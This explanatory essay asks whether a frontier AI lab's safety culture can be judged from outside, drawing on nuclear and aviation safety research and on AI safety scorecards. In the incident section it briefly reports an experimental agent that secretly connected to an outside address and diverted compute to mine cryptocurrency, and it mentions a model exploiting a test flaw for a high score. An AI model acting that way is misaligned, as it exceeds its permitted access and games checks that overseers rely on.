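# Whether an AI Lab's Safety Culture Can Be Defined and Measured from Its Products, Incidents and Staff Retention

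## What safety culture means and how the idea reached AI labs

Safety culture means the shared priorities, assumptions and habits that shape how an organisation handles danger. The phrase comes from the nuclear industry, and investigators and managers have since applied it to airlines, railways, shipping, oil platforms and hospitals. Rules and inspections cover only part of what people do at work. Culture governs much of the rest, including whether an engineer who notices something odd mentions it and whether anyone delays a launch as a result.

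Since about 2023, people have also applied the term "safety culture" to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most people who judge a lab's culture have never worked there, so they rely on what is public: its products, its accidents and the departures of well-known staff. Whether this evidence can support their judgement depends first on what safety culture is, which the experts who coined the term took five years to define.

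### Chernobyl and the 1991 definition

On 26 April 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during an electrical test. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear technology, held a meeting in Vienna that August to review the accident. In the summary report, the agency's expert advisory group, INSAG, used the term "safety culture" for what the plant had lacked. The term spread, but in the foreword to the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), usually cited as INSAG-4, the agency's director general acknowledged that its meaning had remained open and that nobody had explained how to assess safety culture.

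INSAG-4 defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, ahead of every other priority, "nuclear plant safety issues receive the attention warranted by their significance". By this definition, a plant has a safety culture when its people and its management give each safety problem the attention it deserves, even if electricity production suffers. The IAEA's 2016 wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is nearly the same but no longer mentions nuclear plants.

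The definition describes a good culture, but later writers often use the term neutrally, so that every organisation has a safety culture and some have a poor one. The definition also assumes that somebody knows how significant a given problem is. This assumption is usually fair for a reactor but much weaker for an AI model.

INSAG then proposed a way to assess safety culture. It accepted that attitudes are intangible but said they "lead naturally to tangible manifestations", which an assessor can use to test the underlying attitudes. An appendix offers well over a hundred questions for this purpose. The group expected every organisation to respond to a description of good practice with "But this is what we do already", and therefore made many of the questions specific. One is whether managers can name a case in which someone's attitude to safety decided a promotion, and another is what an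 operator would do on reaching a step in a written procedure that he thought was a mistake. A separate list for research organisations includes a question about how staff report new information that may invalidate an earlier safety analysis. A member of the public could answer very few of these questions. INSAG wrote them mainly for self-examination and warned against treating them as a yes/no checklist.

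The experts later revised their verdict on Chernobyl itself. In 1986 they had relied on what Soviet officials told them in Vienna, and the officials had put almost all the blame on the operators. INSAG-7, the group's revised account, which the IAEA published in 1992, found that several of the supposed violations had not been violations. For instance, no rule had forbidden running the reactor below 700 megawatts. INSAG-7 gave much more weight to a design fault that, under some conditions, made the reactor's power rise at first when the control rods were inserted to shut it down. Engineers had discovered this fault in 1983 at Ignalina, a plant of the same type in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and announced that design changes would follow, but never made them.

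INSAG kept its diagnosis and widened it, tracing the accident to deficient safety culture "throughout the Soviet design, operating and regulatory organizations". It also kept one earlier piece of evidence, the operators' disconnection of the emergency cooling system. INSAG now accepted that the chief engineer had approved this and that it had not affected the accident, but still faulted the plant for running the reactor in that state for some eleven hours. The first outside judgement of a safety culture thus survived the loss of a good part of its evidence. Perhaps the experts had seen a real problem that showed itself in many ways, but a sceptic could reply that a diagnosis which fits both versions of events is hard to prove wrong.

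### Three layers, and what an outsider can see

Much of the later work on culture draws on Edgar Schein, an American scholar of organisations, who divided culture into three levels according to how visible each is to a participant or observer. He explains this in *The Structure of Culture*, a chapter of his textbook. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), an expert committee's report on US aviation safety, describes the levels as follows.

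Artefacts are visible practices, such as how people talk to one another, whom the organisation rewards and how it settles conflicts. At an AI lab they include the timing of releases and the system card, a document the lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Espoused values are those the organisation professes in its mission statement and written policies. A lab's main statement of them is its safety framework, the published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Shared assumptions lie beneath both, and people take them so much for granted that neither staff nor leaders can readily put them into words. A lab's staff might assume, for example, that a competitor will release an equally dangerous model within weeks whatever they do, so a delay achieves nothing. That assumption could determine every close decision, even though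 nobody would write it into a policy.

Outsiders can see only the artefacts of a lab's safety culture. A lab's published statement of its values is also an artefact. It shows that somebody wrote and approved the text, but not whether staff believe it or use it when a deadline is near.

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, Schein warned that data from the visible layer of a culture are "easy to obtain but hard to interpret", because observers can describe how a group behaves but often cannot tell why. If a lab postpones a model by a month, its testers may have found a danger and persuaded the company to wait, or the company may have run short of chips, and the public announcement could be identical. A company under criticism can also rewrite its policy page in an afternoon. The National Academies committee quotes a passage in which the organisational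 scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe describe artefacts as the easiest layer to change and assumptions as the hardest.

nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear Safety Culture* quotes Schein's advice to look for conflicts between what an organisation does and what it professes, and then to find out what drives the behaviour. An outsider can spot some of these conflicts. If a lab's framework promises certain tests before release, and the system card shows that the tests finished after it, anyone who reads both documents can see the mismatch. Finding out why it happened requires accounts from people who were involved.

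Culture also differs from safety climate, which is what staff say at a given moment about how much safety counts where they work. Researchers usually measure climate by questionnaire, and the National Academies committee cautions that such surveys represent culture only at the surface and at a single point in time. For example, survey answers may become more negative in the week after a respected safety lead resigns, even though everyone works as before. Schein regarded climate as a product of the underlying assumptions. A change in climate is therefore a reason to investigate whether the culture has changed, but it is not enough to show that it has.

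### Reason's informed culture

Schein's layers describe where culture sits in any organisation, but not what a safe culture contains. For that, the US aviation regulator, among others, has drawn on the applied psychologist James Reason (1938–2025). His major contribution was in risk management and organisational safety, according to Pidgeon, Lieven and colleagues in *James Reason*.

In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) described well-protected systems, such as nuclear plants and airliners, as having many layers of defence. Each layer has gaps, and a serious accident happens only when gaps in every layer line up. He argued that only culture reaches far enough through an organisation to open gaps in every layer and, more insidiously, to let them stay open. No organisation finds all its weaknesses, but he thought good and bad cultures differ in what people do about the ones they already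 know of.

By that test, the control rods are the most damning fact about Chernobyl. Reason's account focuses on the operators, who had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity and who "had never learned to be afraid". He wrote it six years after INSAG had shifted much of the emphasis from the operators to the reactor's design, which shows that even specialists can hold on to the first account of an accident after it has been revised.

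His remedy was an informed culture, in which the people who manage and operate a system have current knowledge of what determines its safety. When accidents are rare, people can't learn enough from them, so staff have to volunteer what they know. An informed culture has four parts.

The first is a reporting culture, in which people own up to mistakes and to near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. According to a list Reason took from two designers of aviation reporting systems, people are persuaded to report when reports are confidential, the office receiving them has no power to discipline, feedback is quick and useful, and the forms are easy to complete. Above all, people need trust. At an AI lab, a researcher might realise that she ran a test for dangerous abilities on an outdated copy of the model, a mistake nobody else would have noticed. In a reporting culture, she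 files a note the same afternoon and hears within days what came of it.

Trust depends on a just culture, which Reason (2000) defined as a shared understanding of where the line falls between blameless and blameworthy actions, not as an amnesty. His 1998 article illustrates the distinction with cases from the safety consultant David Marx. One technician inspects an aircraft's fuselage at night from a work stand, under bright lights, and misses a crack. Another walks underneath with a flashlight and misses it too. Both make the same error, but only the second takes a reckless shortcut. A third also uses a flashlight, but because the stand is broken, there are no lights and the plane is about to leave. Reason holds the company mostly responsible in the third case.

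At an AI lab, two engineers might each leave a model's monitoring off overnight. The first does it because the monitoring software has crashed and her manager wants the run to continue, while the second does it because monitoring slows his experiment. A lab with a just culture would discipline the second engineer, repair the software and talk to the manager.

In the National Academies committee's summary, a flexible culture changes its procedures when they help to create errors. For example, a lab's release process might allow testers five working days, which was enough for a chatbot but is far too little for a model that works unattended for days. A flexible lab would change the timetable rather than tell the testers to drop some tests. Finally, a learning culture turns reports into lasting changes. When a model exploits a flaw in one team's test to get a high score, a lab that learns searches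 the other teams' tests for the same flaw and checks again six months later.

Reason also distinguished what an organisation "has" (its structures, controls and policies) from what it "is" (its members' beliefs and values). He thought both were essential but that the first was easier to change, and he hoped that people who acted differently would in time come to think differently. He was therefore more optimistic than Schein about changing beliefs by changing structures and practices, though the beliefs remain just as hard to observe.

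### From pathological to generative

Other researchers have tried to rank cultures. The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news. DORA's *Generative organizational culture* summarises his three types. Pathological organisations revolve around power and punish the messenger, bureaucratic ones revolve around rules and neglect the messenger, and generative ones focus on performance and cooperate closely. In 2003 the safety researcher Patrick Hudson proposed a five-rung ladder, which *Methodology for the Determination of a Process Safety Culture Index* describes. The right-hand column of the table below adds an invented case in which a tester at an AI lab reports, a week before launch, that the new model gives usable help with cyberattacks.

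| Rung | What drives safety | What the lab does with the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Business goals, and the wish not to get caught by the regulator | The tester's manager asks who else has seen it and drops her from the launch meetings |
| Reactive | Incidents: people take safety seriously but act only afterwards | The launch goes ahead, and a safeguard follows the first known attack |
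| Calculative | Management systems, with much data that managers demand | The finding goes into a risk register, scores just under the threshold, and the launch goes ahead |
| Proactive | Growing involvement of the workforce, less direction from the top | The testers propose a fix and a delay, and managers accept both |
| Generative | Active participation at every level; safety is part of the business | The product team had asked for the test early and left time for bad news |

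On launch day the first three labs look alike to the public, though the calculative lab may well look the best because it produces the most documentation.

### Indicators, validity and the weight of evidence

An indicator is something observable that people take as a sign of something they cannot observe directly. Lagging indicators count harm or failure that has already happened. The obvious one for an AI lab is the number of incidents, meaning events in which an AI system or its developer caused harm or broke a safety boundary. Leading indicators track conditions thought to come before failure, such as overdue safety checks. INSAG-4 recommended both kinds to nuclear plants without using these names. Its lagging indicators were the number and severity of significant events, and its leading indicators were the backlog of work orders and the time that safety systems spend out of service.

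Lagging indicators measure real harm, but they provide few events to count. Reason noted that commercial aviation had stayed at about one fatal accident per million departures for 25 years, and that at such low rates, yearly changes are more likely to be noise than evidence about safety. Leading indicators are more plentiful, but someone has to show that the conditions they measure precede failure.

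Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. The US Federal Aviation Administration had this problem in 2022, when its aviation safety office assessed its own safety culture with a popular, well-established survey of general organisational culture. The survey sorted working styles into "constructive" and "defensive" kinds. The National Academies committee judged that drawing conclusions about safety from those results took "a considerable inferential leap", and the office switched to questions about safety itself.

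Even a valid indicator may be weak evidence, and the likelihood ratio expresses how weak. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | strong culture) ÷ P(evidence | weak culture)

Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of labs with a strong culture and 60% of labs with a weak one publish a detailed system card. The ratio is 1.5, so an observer who thought a lab equally likely to be strong or weak should move from 50% to 60% confidence that it is strong after seeing a card. Now suppose that 10% of strong labs and 1% of weak ones ever cancel a nearly finished product on their testers' advice. The ratio is 10, and a cancellation should move the same observer from 50% to about 91%. If a lab has never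 cancelled a product this way, the observer should drop only to about 48%, because 90% of strong labs and 99% of weak ones haven't either (90 ÷ 99 is about 0.91).

Evidence about a lab's safety culture is useful to the extent that good and bad labs would behave differently, so a virtue that both display is weak evidence. Observers can multiply the likelihood ratios for several pieces of evidence only when the pieces are independent, so they should count five newspaper articles about the same resignation as one piece of evidence.

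### The idea reaches AI

In 2023 the researcher David Manheim argued that AI developers need a safety culture because every other safeguard depends on it, and that this culture will not arise by itself. Audits and standards help people who care about safety but turn into box-ticking among people who do not, as when car makers cheated on emissions tests.

Manheim was pessimistic because he thought AI lacked the conditions that made safety cultures possible elsewhere. A safety culture usually needs agreement about the risks, and AI has none, so INSAG's "attention warranted by their significance" has no settled meaning there. People stay careful when they face immediate danger themselves, but most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others. Other industries maintain safe habits with checklists and drills for known hazards, but these do not suit most AI hazards. The field's existing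 norms came from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their own work, and from start-ups that prize speed. Manheim saw some promise in audits and in red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), but expected audits to help most where a safety culture already existed.

Part of this is not unique to AI. Reason said much the same of nuclear operators, who sit far from the hazard and rarely see anything go wrong, and contrasted them with miners, who have the danger in front of them. The disagreement about what the dangers are is an obstacle more specific to AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also calls safety culture one of the most important human factors in preventing catastrophe, and describes a strong one as treating safety as a key objective of the work instead of a constraint on it.

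The term reached a wider public in May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. Leike was head of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and co-led the company's "Superalignment" team. He wrote in a public post that OpenAI's safety culture and processes had for years "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He added that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities. The IAEA defines safety culture by the priority safety receives, which Leike had been well placed to observe. But his co-lead, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had announced his own departure a couple of days earlier and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Resignations are some evidence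 of a lab's safety culture, but these two leaders of the same team left in the same week with very different messages.

Proposals to test such charges followed. *Affirmative safety* (2024) suggested that developers of advanced AI might have to give evidence of their safety culture, or score well enough in independent assessments. Its model was the IAEA's visiting teams of experts, who review leadership, training and risk reporting at nuclear plants. The underlying disagreement is about whether anyone can measure a lab's culture, and from what vantage point.

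One view is that outsiders can judge a lab's safety culture well enough from its products, incidents, publications and departures, as the scorecards that grade AI companies on safety already try to do. Another is that only people with access to the staff and records can measure it. In line with this view, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to check whether a company actively looks for hidden weaknesses, as well as whether it has policies. A third view is that nobody should try to measure it because, as *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns, culture shapes which safety actions a company's people regard as possible and legitimate, and a company cannot install it like an operating system.

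## The view that culture can be judged from outside

Legislators, customers, journalists and engineers with a job offer have to decide how far to trust a frontier lab without attending its launch meetings or reading its internal messages. Defenders of judgement from outside accept that the public evidence is incomplete, but they think it is good enough to tell a careful lab from a careless one if observers look at what the lab does and give little weight to how it describes itself.

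### The case for judging by conduct

A lab's statement that safety comes first is weak evidence, because a careless lab has as much reason to write it as a careful one. Giving up money, time or market share for safety is better evidence, because a lab that cared little about safety would be less willing to do so. The IAEA's definition centres on priorities, which become visible when they conflict, and outsiders can sometimes see which one the lab put first.

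A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 illustrates the reasoning. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing any lawful use of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused the terms. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, Anthropic forfeited the contract, and the Pentagon then named it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American company. Two days after the refusal, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply classified networks. After a public backlash, it added wording to the deal against domestic surveillance.

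The refusal is much stronger evidence than a policy page would be that Anthropic cares about those two limits. It is weaker evidence about safety culture as a whole, because a chief executive's response to a public ultimatum doesn't show how a team leader responds when a tester finds a problem a week before launch. In June, when interviewers pressed Amodei about Claude's possible role in a strike on a school in Iran, he said he did not know how the military had used the system. Military secrecy may explain why he didn't know, but his lack of knowledge still falls short of Reason's informed culture.

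Defenders of the outside view can reply that the judgment doesn't have to rest on a single act, because a lab's releases, lobbying, treatment of critics and response to accidents each add a little information. Outsiders may even have an advantage over insiders. If Schein is right about shared assumptions, a lab's own staff may not notice theirs, while someone comparing nine labs might see that one of them never delays a release.

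### How the Institute grades nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, applies this approach in a regular scorecard. The fourth edition, Summer 2026, came out in July and covers nine companies. The Institute chose them based on how well their models performed on a public leaderboard, their continued investment and their region. They are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Mistral of France.

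It assesses them on 37 indicators in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (6 indicators), on tests for dangerous abilities
- Current Harms (9), on safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks (4), on the published policies
- Existential Safety (4), on plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities
- Governance and Accountability (4), on company structure and whistleblowing
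- Information Sharing (10), on disclosure and public policy

Staff at the Institute collected evidence until 3 June 2026. Most of it was public: system cards, research papers, benchmark results, interviews with executives and press reports. They also emailed each company a 35-question survey about matters companies seldom disclose, such as whistleblowing rules and internal use of models. Five companies answered.

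The Institute then sent the evidence to seven outside reviewers, most of them professors who work on AI or its governance. Reviewers graded the domains that matched their expertise, giving each company one letter per domain, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). They grade companies against fixed standards rather than ranking them. In Governance and Accountability, for example, an A requires "clear, enforceable accountability across all levels". Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts within a domain. The Institute averages their grades to get each domain score, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

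This procedure gives each domain one sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it contains. The two indicators that bear most directly on safety culture are how a company treats staff who raise concerns and a new one on its safety incidents. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, the treatment of staff would make up 1/4 × 1/6, or about 4%, of the overall score, and incidents 1/9 × 1/6, or about 2%. A company that rose from F to A on its treatment of staff and changed nothing else would then gain only 0.17 points overall. Reviewers may give these indicators much more weight, but no one can check this from the published grades.

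### The results, and how OpenAI lost its plus

No company scored above C+. Existential Safety was the weakest domain, with no grade above D+. Reviewers also criticised four leading labs for weakening their pledges to pause development. The table compares the new scores with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (Winter edition, December 2025).

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change | Answered the survey |
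|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | +0.22 | 2026 only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D−) | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D−) | 0.87 (D−) | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | −0.52 | 2025 only |
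| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 (F) | – | No |

OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C almost entirely because of where the Future of Life Institute sets the boundary between the two. A C+ requires 2.3 points, and OpenAI's score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, but its grade stayed at C. If the Institute had instead given each score the nearest letter grade, OpenAI would have kept its C+, because 2.28 is 0.02 from a C+ and 0.28 from a C. The Institute lists 2.28 as a C in its tables but still calls it a C+ in one passage of its results.

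A drop of 0.03 is also small enough to come from differences in how reviewers grade. One step on the letter scale is worth 0.3 or 0.4 points. If five reviewers grade each domain and one of them lowers one grade by 0.3, the domain score falls by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01. Three such changes would account for OpenAI's whole decline. Between the two editions, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the Institute added two indicators.

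OpenAI's domain grades changed more than its overall grade. It fell in Risk Assessment (B to C+), Governance (C+ to C) and Information Sharing (B to B−), and rose in Current Harms (C− to C) and Existential Safety (D to D+). For questions about culture, the Governance grade is a better starting point than the lost plus in its overall grade.

The larger changes in ranking are also hard to interpret. Meta started answering the survey and rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Both changes had other causes, including a fuller safety framework at Meta and the mass production of sexualised images with xAI's Grok. DeepSeek fell furthest of all, although its participation in the survey had not changed. Still, a company that stops answering questions gives reviewers less to credit, so its score can fall even if nothing inside the company has changed.

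Anthropic scored higher than xAI in all six domains, so no reweighting of the domains could reverse their order. OpenAI scored slightly higher than Anthropic in Risk Assessment, although both received the same letter grade, so giving that domain nearly all the weight would put OpenAI first. The Index therefore supports broad distinctions in documented practice much better than fine ones. Whether those distinctions also reflect differences in culture depends on the evidence used to grade the companies.

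### Reporting culture as seen from outside

The indicator closest to safety culture is "Reporting Culture and Whistleblowing Track Record". It covers whether employees can raise safety concerns without fear and expect a response, which is close to Reason's reporting culture. The Future of Life Institute separates it from the quality of the written whistleblowing policy, reasoning that a good policy fails if the workplace climate suppresses reports. The indicator draws on six kinds of evidence: past whistleblowing cases, the use of non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, signals from leaders about dissent, third-party evidence on whether staff feel safe to speak, leaks, and departures linked to safety.

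According to the Institute's notes on best practice, a company should have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. Evidence from those 24 months should count twice as much as older evidence, so that companies get credit for reform. None of the nine companies' entries includes such a survey, so reviewers had to rely on the other evidence.

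Anthropic's entry is the most favourable. The company renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024 and publicly backed a Californian law that protects whistleblowers, and the Institute knew of no recent case of retaliation there. OpenAI's entry includes the safety-related resignations and exit-agreement disputes of 2024. It also includes the dismissal in January 2026 of an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature. OpenAI gave sexual discrimination as the reason. Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Insiders at xAI leaked that the company had asked more than 200 employees to film their faces for training data.

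Much of this evidence has little to do with the dangers of AI. Google DeepMind's entry includes an AI engineer who says Google fired him unfairly for protesting against military work, which Google disputes. But it also includes a former director in Google's cloud division who had complained of a drunken supervisor, and a saleswoman in Google's British business who had reported a manager's sexual boasting. A judge dismissed the saleswoman's claims. Alibaba's entry is about a woman the company fired in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault.

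Including such cases is defensible because an engineer who has seen a colleague lose her job over one kind of complaint may keep quiet about another. But the method puts large companies at a disadvantage, since they have more employees, more disputes and more press coverage. A fair comparison would need the number of complaints and what happened to the people who made them, and the companies hold that information.

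For DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, the Institute found no public record of whistleblowing, retaliation or leaks. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted in the companies' favour that nobody had reported retaliation. All three companies received an F for Governance and Accountability, the domain that contains this indicator.

The absence of publicised retaliation is weak evidence about whether a lab's staff can speak freely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of labs where staff can speak freely go two years without a publicised case, and that 85% of labs where staff are afraid do too. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so an observer who was 50% confident that staff could speak freely should become only about 53% confident after two years without a case. A low number of leaks is just as hard to interpret. The Institute considers it a good sign because it suggests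 that the company resolves problems internally, but employees may also not leak because they are afraid.

### The new incident indicator

The Future of Life Institute added "Major Safety Incidents and Response" in the Summer edition as a "reality check" on what companies say about their safety work. Reviewers consider whether a company's products caused or could have caused serious harm, whether the company disclosed the event, and what it then fixed.

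An outsider can learn more from a company's response to an incident than from the incident. During training, an experimental Alibaba agent opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, without any instruction to do so. The company's firewall caught it, the developers described it in their research paper, and reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with handling it properly. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million records, including users' chats, open to anyone on the internet. Someone secured it within about half an hour of a warning from the security firm Wiz, but DeepSeek never replied to Wiz and had no published contact for such warnings.

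Occasionally an incident reveals a decision that outsiders would not otherwise hear about. In 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack but allegedly rejected the recommendation. It first said that the case had not met its threshold for contacting the police, and its chief executive later apologised and promised looser criteria. If the reports are accurate, they are close to direct evidence of how managers handled a warning from staff, but they describe only one warning, which became public only because of the attack.

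The indicator also groups very different events. Anthropic's entry includes a spying campaign in which attackers misused Claude. Anthropic detected and disclosed the campaign itself. Mistral's entry is the theft of its source code by hackers. Several of the incidents listed for OpenAI and Google are lawsuits over deaths, whose allegations the companies contest. A company with hundreds of millions of users will also have more incidents than a small one with the same safety practices.

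Outsiders can't tell how much the new indicator affected the grades, because there are no fixed weights or published individual grades. OpenAI's Current Harms grade rose from C− to C in the same edition that added a long list of alleged deaths and violent crimes to its entry. Four of the domain's nine indicators are benchmark results, on which reviewers thought OpenAI did well, and these may have outweighed the incidents.

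### What a score for written promises measures

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, uses a narrower kind of public evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores are based only on the frameworks, not on system cards, research papers or news. Each criterion is scored at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 50% means the framework covers the criterion moderately well but with important gaps, and 75% means the coverage is substantially detailed. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider".

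The scores were low, with a median of 18% and a high of 34%, for Anthropic. A company that copied the best available wording on every criterion would have scored 54%. The scores are for the 2025 frameworks, and several companies have since rewritten theirs.

Three of the criteria concern culture. "Tone from the top" covers whether leaders commit to managing risk, "risk culture" covers whether awareness of risk is part of daily work, and "speak-up culture" covers whether staff can report problems safely. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on risk culture. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, because it promised regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of risk.

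xAI scored 50% for risk culture and 75% for speak-up culture. In support of the 50%, Stelling and colleagues cite a passage in which xAI says it may survey employees for their views on important future developments in AI. Such a survey would collect forecasts. It would not show whether anyone had acted on an employee's last warning. The 75% reflects a promise to protect whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That is a more relevant promise, but it is still only a promise. In mid-2026, the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for Governance and Accountability and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

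OpenAI, by contrast, scored 25% for speak-up culture because its framework mentions a policy on raising concerns but doesn't promise not to retaliate. OpenAI makes that promise in a separate public document, which SaferAI's method leaves out. xAI scored three times as high as OpenAI on this criterion because of where each company had published its statements.

So a score for "speak-up culture" measures how firmly and fully a company has committed itself, in one document, to practices that a good culture would include. In Schein's terms, it measures espoused values. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's practices may exceed or fall short of what it writes, and that outsiders can't tell which without independent audits. Their example of poor follow-through is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card after undertaking to share its test results. They also warn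 that they score whether a process exists on paper, not how good it is.

The strongest defence of scoring promises is that outsiders can hold a company to a written promise. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed many instances of "would" in its framework to "may" and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and its scores fell accordingly. California's law SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. If regulators enforce it, careless labs will have a reason to promise less, so a firm promise will be better evidence of a good safety culture than it is now.

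High scores may currently come most easily to companies with little at stake. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, but also that these companies face less pressure to carry out what they publish. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for speak-up culture and came third overall. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

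The two scorecards also disagree about some companies. SaferAI put Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), while the Institute's Winter 2025 edition put Google DeepMind far ahead, at 2.08 against 1.10. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments, whereas the Institute also counts research, testing and conduct. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that neither result can replace the other, and that a headline about which lab is "safer" depends on what the scorers chose to count.

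### Why the Institute scores anyway

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. It also accepts that focusing on documentable practices "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

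In the Winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to "foster a culture that takes frontier-level risks more seriously", and in the Summer edition it urged Meta to bring its culture into line with its whistleblowing policy. The Institute inferred Meta's culture from its conduct, in the first case its readiness to release model weights and in the second its pursuit of a former employee. These inferences may well be right, but the Institute has no separate measure of culture to check them against.

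Scorers can avoid this difficulty by making narrower claims. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford have published since October 2023, grades developers on how much they disclose about their models. Such a grade can be based on public documents alone. Readers go wrong when they treat openness as a sign of care, because a lab can disclose poor practices or keep good ones secret.

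The Institute's main argument for grading companies on safety is that they would otherwise grade themselves. Its reviewers judged that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match how those companies behaved commercially and towards legislation. The Institute says it chose indicators on which it could find meaningful differences between companies, and it keeps most of them the same between editions so that readers can follow changes. The scores can serve these purposes without predicting accidents, which is a harder test.

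Scoring labs may also lead them to disclose more. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Google DeepMind has given the Institute details of an unpublished whistleblowing policy, and Meta answered the survey in 2026 after skipping it in 2025. A lab that wanted a better grade for reporting culture could likewise run the anonymous staff survey the Institute recommends and publish the results, whether good or bad.

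## The view that culture can be measured only from inside

People who think safety culture can be measured only from inside usually start with an anonymous staff survey, such as the one the Future of Life Institute recommends. They argue that culture consists mostly of small decisions that nobody announces. A manager decides whether to ask a follow-up question about an odd result in a training log, and a test team short of time decides which test to drop. Staff make many such decisions every week, and few leave a public trace. Someone inside can ask the manager what he did, sit in on the next meeting and check whether anybody followed up on the result.

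Defenders of this view don't trust any single inside method either. A questionnaire can reach everyone, but it records only what people are willing to say. Interviews bring out reasons, but only from the people the assessors have time to meet. Observers see behaviour, but people may be more careful when watched, and written records cover only what people chose to write down. Because each method has different flaws, assessors learn most by comparing them. Suppose 90% of a lab's staff say that managers act on safety reports, but the lab's own database shows that 40% of last year's reports never got a reply. Either staff don't know what happens to reports or they didn't answer candidly, and the assessors can then investigate which.

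### How a safety-climate questionnaire works

The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar published the first influential safety-climate questionnaire in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1980. He gave its 40 items to 20 production workers at each of 20 Israeli factories. The items covered eight topics, including managers' attitudes to safety, the effect of safe conduct on promotion, the effect of the required work pace on safety, and the safety officer's standing.

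Zohar asked workers mainly about what they had noticed at their factory, and much less about their own values. Almost everyone will agree that safety matters to them. But workers can see whether a careful colleague gets promoted, so their answers about that give information about the factory as well as about themselves.

He found that workers in the same factory tended to agree, and he used each factory's average as the measure of its climate. Factories with higher averages tended to have safety programmes that experienced inspectors judged more effective. Workers' views of management's attitude were among the most important parts of the score. The inspectors' judgement was a useful outside check, but it is not an accident record, and the statistical link between surveys and accidents needs separate evidence.

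Zohar later shifted his focus from whole companies to teams. In a study of 53 work groups at one manufacturing company, published in 2000, he asked workers about their immediate supervisor's conduct. Members of the same group tended to agree, but the groups differed even though they all worked under the same company policies.

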